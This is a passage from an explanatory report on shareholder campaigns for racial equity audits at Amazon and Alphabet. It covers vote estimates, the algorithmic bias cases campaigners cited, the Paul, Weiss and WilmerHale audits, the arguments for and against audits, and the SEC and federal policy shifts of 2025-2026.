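Both claims depend on Alphabet's dual-class share structure. Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten, and Class C shares have none. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, controlled just over 51 percent of the voting power through their Class B shares while owning less than 12 percent of the stock. Alphabet does not publish voting results by class, so any figure for outside shareholders is an estimate. The figures in the table are calculated on the assumption that the founders held 51 percent of the voting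 power and cast all of it against the proposal.

| Share of all voting power cast | Founders' share of votes cast | Support among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51% | 46% |
| 92% | 55% | 50% |
| 87% | 59% | 54% |
| 78% | 65% | 65% |

Most outside shareholders therefore supported the proposal if turnout was below about 92 percent. Turnout at a later Alphabet meeting was about 87 percent, which would put outside support at 54 percent. Open MIC's figure requires turnout closer to 80 percent, allowing for the other directors and officers it excluded. As You Sow's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Call on Alphabet to Address Growing Water Risks* (2022) equates 22.6 percent support for a different proposal at the same meeting with 64 percent of independent shareholders. The two groups evidently made similar assumptions about insiders, so their agreement does not confirm the estimate.

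Color of Change was probably right that most outside votes favoured an audit, but "most shareholders" was an overstatement, because owners of Class C shares had no vote and a large fund's votes counted for far more than those of many small investors.

Investors filed a similar proposal after the 2022 meeting, but it did not reach a vote. *Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in the database of the investor network PRI, lists it as withdrawn.

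### Why campaigners wanted algorithms included

The campaigners' first argument for including algorithms is the number of people they affect. Amazon's audit would cover about a million workers, whereas billions of people use Google Search and YouTube. A small bias in a widely used product can therefore affect more people than a serious bias in hiring.

That bias can be unintentional. Software that sorts images or text usually learns from examples that people have labelled, and if those people misjudge Black people or leave them out of the examples, the software will tend to make more mistakes about them. In a letter to shareholders, the Nathan Cummings Foundation (2022) cited research showing that an Alphabet tool for detecting hate speech was up to twice as likely to mark tweets as offensive when they were in African American Vernacular English. This is disparate impact, and a review of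 the company's written policies would not find it.

The argument's next step is that only the company has the data to measure such effects, since outsiders can see individual results but not how often they occur or whom they affect. If all this is right, an audit that covers only employment will miss the largest harms.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a harm can reach more people without being more severe. A warehouse injury or a lost job can do more damage to one person than a biased search result does to thousands. It does follow that an auditor who never examines the products cannot know which harms are largest. Some of the campaigners' examples support the argument better than others, and most describe software from 2021 or earlier, so they cannot establish how the 2026 versions behave.

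Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas. By January 2018 Google had removed gorillas from the labels in response, according to an article in The Verge that Color of Change cites. This prevented the insult from recurring, but it did not show that the software had become better at recognising Black people. In another case from the foundation's letter, Google's image software labelled a thermometer a "gun" in a dark-skinned person's hand and an "electronic device" in a white person's. That comparison is evidence that the error happened, but not of how often.

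Color of Change cites the scholar Safiya Umoja Noble on image searches for "Black girls" that returned pornographic results. Alphabet's board wrote in 2022 that it had improved its algorithms to reduce stereotypical results and kept updating its filters, but it gave no measurements. Color of Change also blames Google Search for helping to radicalise Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015. An auditor could reconstruct what Google tended to show for Roof's searches, but could not determine how far those results changed him.

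Google's handling of advertising keywords is the best example of why auditors need inside access. The Markup found that Google stopped advertisers from using "Black Lives Matter" to find YouTube videos while allowing "White lives matter". Google then blocked almost all the hate terms on The Markup's list, but it also blocked more social justice terms, including "Black excellence" and "civil rights". Its new blocking method made it impossible for outsiders to repeat the investigation.

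The letter to Alphabet's shareholders says that Google's software often failed to recognise darker-skinned faces as faces. At Amazon, the worry was mainly about police using its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to identify people. Google's software missed people, whereas Rekognition could point the police to the wrong person. Even perfectly accurate software would not have satisfied critics who objected to the surveillance itself. Amazon had a moratorium on police use by June 2021, according to ICCR's *Shareholders’ ESG Proposals Make Significant Gains at Amazon* (2021), but Open MIC's director wanted it extended to every government agency.

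Critics complained that Amazon's Ring and Neighbors led users to report people of color as suspicious more often than they reported others. The bias may come from the users, but the company decides what they can post and who sees it. Amazon's board pointed out that Ring had completed a civil rights audit with New York University's Policing Project in 2021, so Amazon had already accepted an outside review of one of its products.

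### Objections to a wider audit

Amazon and Google were already doing human rights work, so another review might cover much of the same ground at extra cost. In 2020 an independent assessor confirmed that Google was making good-faith efforts to follow the principles of the Global Network Initiative, an industry and civil society body. But that initiative deals with freedom of expression and privacy, so a good result does not establish that a product treats racial groups equally. Amazon was carrying out a human rights assessment to identify the most important issues, which DiNapoli's office considered already obvious. The filers added in Amazon's *Item 18—Shareholder Proposal Requesting a Diversity and Equity Audit* that Starbucks had faced controversies over race even after similar human rights reporting, and then commissioned a racial equity audit.

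Amazon's complaint about unlimited scope is harder to answer. An audit of every policy, product and contract at a company that size could take years and examine nothing closely. The SEC decided only whether shareholders could vote on the idea, not whether an auditor could carry it out. The Alphabet proposal partly addressed the problem by giving civil rights groups and workers a say in what to examine. An auditor could also start with a few products that affect many people or can do serious harm. But Color of Change called anything less than the full scope at Amazon "a sham", which left little room for such a compromise.

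Trade secrets are also a real concern. For example, publishing a company's full list of blocked advertising terms would help people evade it. Both proposals allowed the company to leave confidential information out of the public report, which protects the company but could also let executives withhold the evidence that readers need to judge the findings. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse suggests a middle course, in which the company publishes its method and error rates by race without releasing its code or users' records.

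Amazon chose a law firm for its audit, and Alphabet's outside adviser was a lawyer. Lawyers are well suited to interviewing staff and comparing policies with the law, but finding out whether a classifier makes more errors about Black users requires engineers, statisticians and suitable data. A law firm can hire those specialists, but if it doesn't, its report may discuss the company's algorithms without testing them.

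For a real test, an auditor would need enough access to run the live system on matched inputs that differ only in a signal of race, and to compare actual outcomes across racial groups. Since many companies do not record users' race, the auditor may also need to estimate it without exposing anyone, as Airbnb's research partner does. It is just as important that the auditor be independent of the company and free to choose the tests, report failures without its approval and repeat the work after the software changes. Outsiders have no guarantee that they can continue their tests. Airbnb shut down the Harvard researchers' accounts during their experiment, and Google's new blocking method ended The Markup's.

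## What the Amazon and Google audits examined, and what followed (2022 to 2026)

Amazon's audit left out the company's products altogether. Google's covered them, but the auditors, lawyers from WilmerHale, described no test of any product.

### Amazon's audit of its hourly workers

Amazon announced in April 2022 that Loretta Lynch, a former US attorney general and a partner at the law firm Paul, Weiss, would lead its audit. She would look for disparate racial impacts on hourly employees in the United States. According to CBS News' *Amazon is planning a racial equity audit of its workforce*, one reason shareholders wanted an audit was the case of Charlotte Newman, a Black woman with a Harvard MBA. Newman alleged in a lawsuit that Amazon hired her one grade below the senior manager job she had applied for and then asked her to do the senior work. She was a corporate employee, so Lynch's audit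 would not cover complaints like hers.

Color of Change objected to the audit's scope from the start. The petition *Tell Amazon to conduct a full racial equity audit now!* said the audit left out products, police contracts, executive decisions, Black corporate workers and the Black-owned businesses that Amazon undercuts. It told Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that the results of an audit with this scope would be "nothing more than invalid". In *Amazon can follow up its first unionized warehouse* (2022), an email to supporters, the group added Ring doorbells and algorithms to the list of omissions.

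That was too strong, because a narrow audit can still produce sound findings about the people it covers, and Amazon's warehouse workers were among those Color of Change was most worried about. It wrote in the same petition that they suffered serious injuries at twice the rate of other US warehouse workers in 2020.

Amazon released the report on 30 August 2024, the Friday before a holiday weekend. It posted a short account on its website but issued no formal press announcement, according to HR Brew's *As some companies publicly back away from DE&I, Amazon quietly stands firm*. The audit covered more than 750,000 hourly workers. Paul, Weiss held listening sessions around the country, surveyed thousands of hourly operations staff, read hundreds of documents and interviewed managers and senior leaders.

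The auditors praised Amazon's 13 affinity groups, employee-run networks for people who share a background or identity, but thought the company could promote them better to hourly staff. They recommended offering the hiring process in more languages than English and Spanish, and training employees about unconscious bias. They also advised Amazon to monitor its data on complaints and performance management to make sure outcomes were fair across demographic groups.

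This last recommendation is the most revealing, because Amazon had hired Lynch to find out whether outcomes differed by race. Amazon wrote in its summary that the report "does not suggest needed structural changes" to its policies and programmes. But the summary gives no rates of promotion, discipline or dismissal by race and does not mention injuries, so readers cannot tell how Black workers fared compared with white workers.

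Amazon answered some recommendations by citing measures it already had in place. One was SayHi Translate, a tool it had introduced in 2022 that translates conversations on handheld devices in 72 languages. Amazon also described a system that alerts hourly workers to openings that fit their experience, but gave no figures on who had been promoted through it.

### Google's undisclosed audit

Alphabet retained WilmerHale in September 2021, two months before the Nathan Cummings Foundation filed its proposal for an audit. Alphabet's 2022 proxy statement named Debo Adegbile of WilmerHale as an adviser but did not disclose that he was leading an audit. When shareholders voted that June, the audit had been under way for about nine months, according to WilmerHale's dates.

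The public learned of Google's audit on 3 March 2023, when the company released WilmerHale's *Report On Google Civil Rights Audit* (2023). Investors had by then filed a second proposal urging Alphabet to "join peers like Apple, Amazon, and Facebook" in commissioning an audit, evidently unaware that it already had. ICCR (2023) lists that proposal as "Withdrawn for Agreement" but does not give the terms. The agreement probably included publishing the audit, since the investors had asked for a published one.

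The Washington Post's *Google conducting civil rights audit, caving to years of pressure* raised a question about the auditor's independence. WilmerHale had represented two cloud software companies, Stackdriver and Orbitera, when Google bought them in 2014 and 2016. Because it acted for the sellers rather than Google, those deals did not mean it was reviewing its own client's past conduct. WilmerHale was also representing Twitter in a Supreme Court case about whether social networks, including YouTube, could be liable for terrorist content. That case is more awkward, because a win for Twitter would also help YouTube. The Post printed no reply from WilmerHale. Google's head of civil rights, Chanelle Hardy, said that the company was "committed to constantly improving" but did not address the auditor's independence.

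### What WilmerHale examined

Google's audit was much wider than Amazon's. WilmerHale reviewed Google's workforce, its products and its social programmes, including grants, job training and spending with minority-owned suppliers. The lawyers interviewed more than 200 employees, read internal policies and reports, and consulted over a dozen civil rights organisations and other outsiders. They did not name these organisations, so the report doesn't show whether Color of Change was one of them.

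In the workplace section, WilmerHale warned that because Google's best practices for inclusive hiring were optional, teams might use them unevenly. It recommended regular training in the practices and holding leaders accountable for following them. It also noted that Google reported "Asian" employees as a single group, which could hide large differences within it. Retention of Black and Latino employees in the United States had improved, while more Native American employees had left in 2021.

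WilmerHale reviewed how YouTube staff write rules on hate speech, how software flags videos and how human reviewers decide what to remove. YouTube had been relying partly on volunteers from employee affinity groups to spot problems in new rules. WilmerHale wanted paid civil rights experts to do this because some volunteers did not want the burden. It also recommended that YouTube consider a rule against deliberately misgendering people.

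The lawyers noted that Google had never let advertisers target people by race. Since 2020 it had also stopped advertisers of jobs, housing and credit from targeting by postal code, which can work as a substitute for race in a segregated city. However, the report does not mention the blocked advertising keywords that The Markup had exposed, which were one of Color of Change's main reasons for demanding an audit.

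The section on AI takes up about a page and a half of a 20-page report. WilmerHale reviewed Google's 2018 AI Principles, which include a commitment to avoid "unfair bias", and the teams responsible for applying them. It recommended a company-wide system for finding and fixing civil rights problems in every AI product. Central review teams would need detailed knowledge of the products, and product teams would learn to recognise risks, pass difficult cases upward and make technical fixes.

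These recommendations are sensible and could lead to the product testing that campaigners wanted. But the lawyers reported no error rates and no comparison of how any system treated Black and white users. They also said they had reviewed Google's policies on responsible AI research, but made no observations about them. Gebru had left Google after a dispute over a research paper, so these policies were an obvious subject for an audit.

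Google had some of the data needed for such a test. In 2021 YouTube began letting US creators report their race, so it could examine how its systems treated videos from different communities. WilmerHale encouraged Google to keep analysing the data but gave no results. The firm also left out proprietary, confidential and legally privileged information, so it may have seen more than it published.

| | Amazon (2024) | Google (2023) |
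|---|---|---|
| Scope | Hourly US employees | Workforce, products and social programmes, mainly in the US |
| Auditor | Paul, Weiss, led by Loretta Lynch | WilmerHale, led by Debo Adegbile and Michelle Nicole Diamond |
| Algorithms | Products outside the scope | Review of policies and oversight; no tests described |
| Data published | No outcomes by race in Amazon's summary | Spending and programme figures; no error rates by race |
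| Follow-up | General promise of continued improvement | Recommended updates to Alphabet's board; no schedule for public reports |

### Other companies, and the campaigners' assessment

Demand for audits was growing quickly when Amazon and Google began theirs. KPMG counted 19 shareholder proposals for audits in 2021 and more than twice as many in 2022 (McGirt, 2023, *Former Attorney General Loretta Lynch says DEI audits are critical*). Apple agreed to an audit in 2022 after shareholder pressure, and Uber and Microsoft also made commitments.

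Agreeing to an audit did not settle the matter. In 2023 Color of Change and six other groups wrote to 19 companies that had promised audits or were carrying them out. Hip Hop Caucus, a non-profit that uses hip hop culture to encourage political participation, published the groups' assessment. They named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Uber among the companies that had made too little progress. The groups had three criteria:

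- The auditor should be independent, with expertise in civil rights and enough resources.
- The audit should cover policies, practices and products, and the auditor should seek out the people whom the company's conduct affects most.
- The company should publish the findings and an action plan, then report its progress to a clear timetable.

Most of the 19 companies failed on the second point because they had not sought out the Black, Indigenous and other people of color most affected. The groups considered the audits at Airbnb and State Street, an asset manager, the clearest examples of those that had met expectations. But in the same statement, they criticised State Street, BlackRock, Vanguard and Fidelity for how they had voted on racial equity proposals at other companies' meetings in 2023.

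Color of Change praised Airbnb mainly for its follow-up, since the company had published booking rates by race. Airbnb's 2016 review fits the first criterion less well, because a working group of its staff helped produce it. Color of Change was also Airbnb's partner on Project Lighthouse, so it was partly judging its own work when it praised the company.

By the same criteria, Google's audit did well on breadth and on consulting outsiders, but WilmerHale's report contains no timetable. Amazon's audit fell short on the second criterion because of its scope, regardless of how carefully Paul, Weiss did the work.

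### The case against racial equity audits

Some shareholders thought Amazon should never have agreed to an audit. In 2023 they asked it to report on the costs and benefits of its diversity programmes. In their supporting statement, reproduced in PRI's *Costs associated with diversity, equity and inclusion programs at AMAZON.COM, INC*, they argued that racial equity requires discrimination, because its leading advocates treat any racial disparity as proof of racism and want to correct it by favouring some races over others. They said this could violate the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and would put race ahead of merit.

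They also objected to audits themselves, calling them "non-neutral evaluations designed to embarrass the companies that conduct them". They expected audits to divide employees and distract managers, and complained that some auditors charged more than $2,000 an hour. They wrote that a company that published the findings could face boycotts, government investigations and meritless discrimination claims.

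Lynch gave McGirt the opposite view, arguing that a company may have many diversity programmes without knowing whether they work. She said an audit checks whether its commitments are "giving you the results that you want to see". She expected a backlash and did not think it would last. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, had dismissed audits as "bureaucracy and BS" before his bank agreed to one covering its $30 billion racial equity pledge.

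The filers' discrimination argument concerns what a company does after an audit. Measuring whether Black workers receive more warnings than white workers for the same conduct does not favour anyone. If the cause is a vague rule that managers apply unevenly, the company can rewrite the rule for everybody. The argument is stronger against a remedy such as a hiring target based on race.

The filers' warning about lawsuits is harder to dismiss. A published finding of racial disparity could help a plaintiff, so companies have a reason to hire law firms, whose advice they can often keep confidential. The filers used this risk to argue against an audit, but it is also a reason to expect that companies will leave the most important evidence out of the published version.

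The 2023 proposal received only 0.83 percent of votes, but that result doesn't measure support for racial equity audits. Anima, an Italian asset manager, said it voted no because Amazon already described its diversity work publicly and did not produce a cost-benefit analysis for any other initiative.

### Federal policy changes course

In 2025 the federal government adopted much of the opponents' position. An executive order of 21 January directed agencies to act against private-sector diversity programmes that the administration considered illegal, and to identify large companies for possible investigation. A second order, on 23 April, directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. The orders did not repeal the underlying statutes, and workers can still sue an employer over disparate impact. But a company that discovered a practice with a disparate impact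 now faced less risk of federal action if it left the practice alone, and more if it responded with a programme aimed at a particular race.

In December 2024, before either order and less than four months after releasing its audit, Amazon told employees that it was winding down diversity programmes it considered outdated. In February 2025, after the first order, Google told its staff that it would no longer set hiring targets for underrepresented groups. Alphabet's board had cited the company's hiring goals in 2022 when it advised shareholders to vote against an audit. Amazon did publish its 2024 workforce data by race and job category, but those figures do not show whether it treats people in the same job alike.

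Thakur (2026), in *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'*, links this retreat to the courts. In April 2026 the Supreme Court sharply limited challenges to voting maps that weaken the influence of voters of color. Thakur argues that the Court and the technology companies both mistakenly believe that ignoring race produces fairness. If a company refuses to record or estimate race, an audit cannot determine whether its software makes more errors about Black people.

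### Fewer routes to a shareholder vote

Investors were also losing the SEC staff review that had brought audits to a vote. In 2021 Amazon had to include the audit proposal in its proxy statement after the SEC's staff declined to support leaving it out. In November 2025 the staff stopped giving their views on most companies' requests to exclude proposals. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026) reports that they stopped responding altogether on 14 August 2026. If Amazon excluded the same proposal today, the New York fund would probably have to sue to get a vote.

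New York City's employee pension fund sued AT&T in February 2026 for excluding a shareholder proposal about publishing workforce diversity data. AT&T had called the subject ordinary business, the same argument Amazon tried in 2021. The two sides settled, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026). Jones Day counted five lawsuits over excluded proposals in one month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. A large pension fund can afford such a case, but the cost would usually rule it out for an investor with a few thousand dollars of stock.

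On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed going further and repealing the federal rule on shareholder proposals, in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026). State law and each company's governing documents would then determine what investors could put to a vote. A shareholder might still raise a proposal at the meeting, but the SEC also wants to give management more freedom to cast other shareholders' proxy votes on proposals left out of the proxy statement, unless those shareholders opt out. The SEC allowed 60 days for comments after publication.

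Investors had argued against repeal in a petition that ESG Dive reported in July. They called the rule one of the few ways dispersed shareholders could hold managers to account. They were willing to let the SEC's staff stop judging disputes as long as the rule survived.

### Color of Change and the turn to state law

Robinson left Color of Change at the start of 2025, and Nadine Smith, who had founded and led the gay and transgender rights group Equality Florida, became president and chief executive on 12 January 2026. When it announced her appointment, Color of Change (2025) listed its main work of the past year. The list included protecting Black voters, fighting redistricting, and lobbying on taxes and the federal budget, but not audits.

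Color of Change has not renounced civil rights audits. When it announced the hiring of a general counsel in May 2026, Color of Change (2026) still described its aim as holding "corporations, government, and platforms accountable", and Smith named AI-generated disinformation as a new threat. The announcement also described growing legal and political attacks on civil rights organisations. Such attacks may leave a group less time for a campaign that takes years and ends in a voluntary report.

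Other civil rights groups have put more effort into legislation. The Lawyers' Committee drafted a model bill, the *Online Civil Rights Act*, on discrimination by AI and other algorithms. It has also studied how state laws against discrimination by businesses could apply to online commerce, and worked on legislation in Washington, D.C. Its president, Damon Hewitt, wrote an essay on why state law is "critical" to holding technology companies accountable. The essay appears in *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), a collection that the Leadership Conference published in September 2026.

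This mostly adds to the pressure on companies rather than replacing it. Hewitt's is one of seven essays in the collection, and in January 2026 The Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology* addressed an open letter and a petition directly to technology companies. In her essay, Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, advises employers who buy AI tools to test each one on their own data before relying on it and to monitor its effects afterwards. Employers could do this without waiting for the developer to agree to an audit, though Burrows concedes that vendors are unlikely to reveal much about how their products work.

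A state law can require a company to test its software and penalise it for refusing, which no shareholder vote at Amazon or Alphabet could do. Such a law may not be secure, however. In August 2026, civil rights advocates warned that new federal policies could hinder states from regulating discriminatory AI (Brown, 2026, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*).
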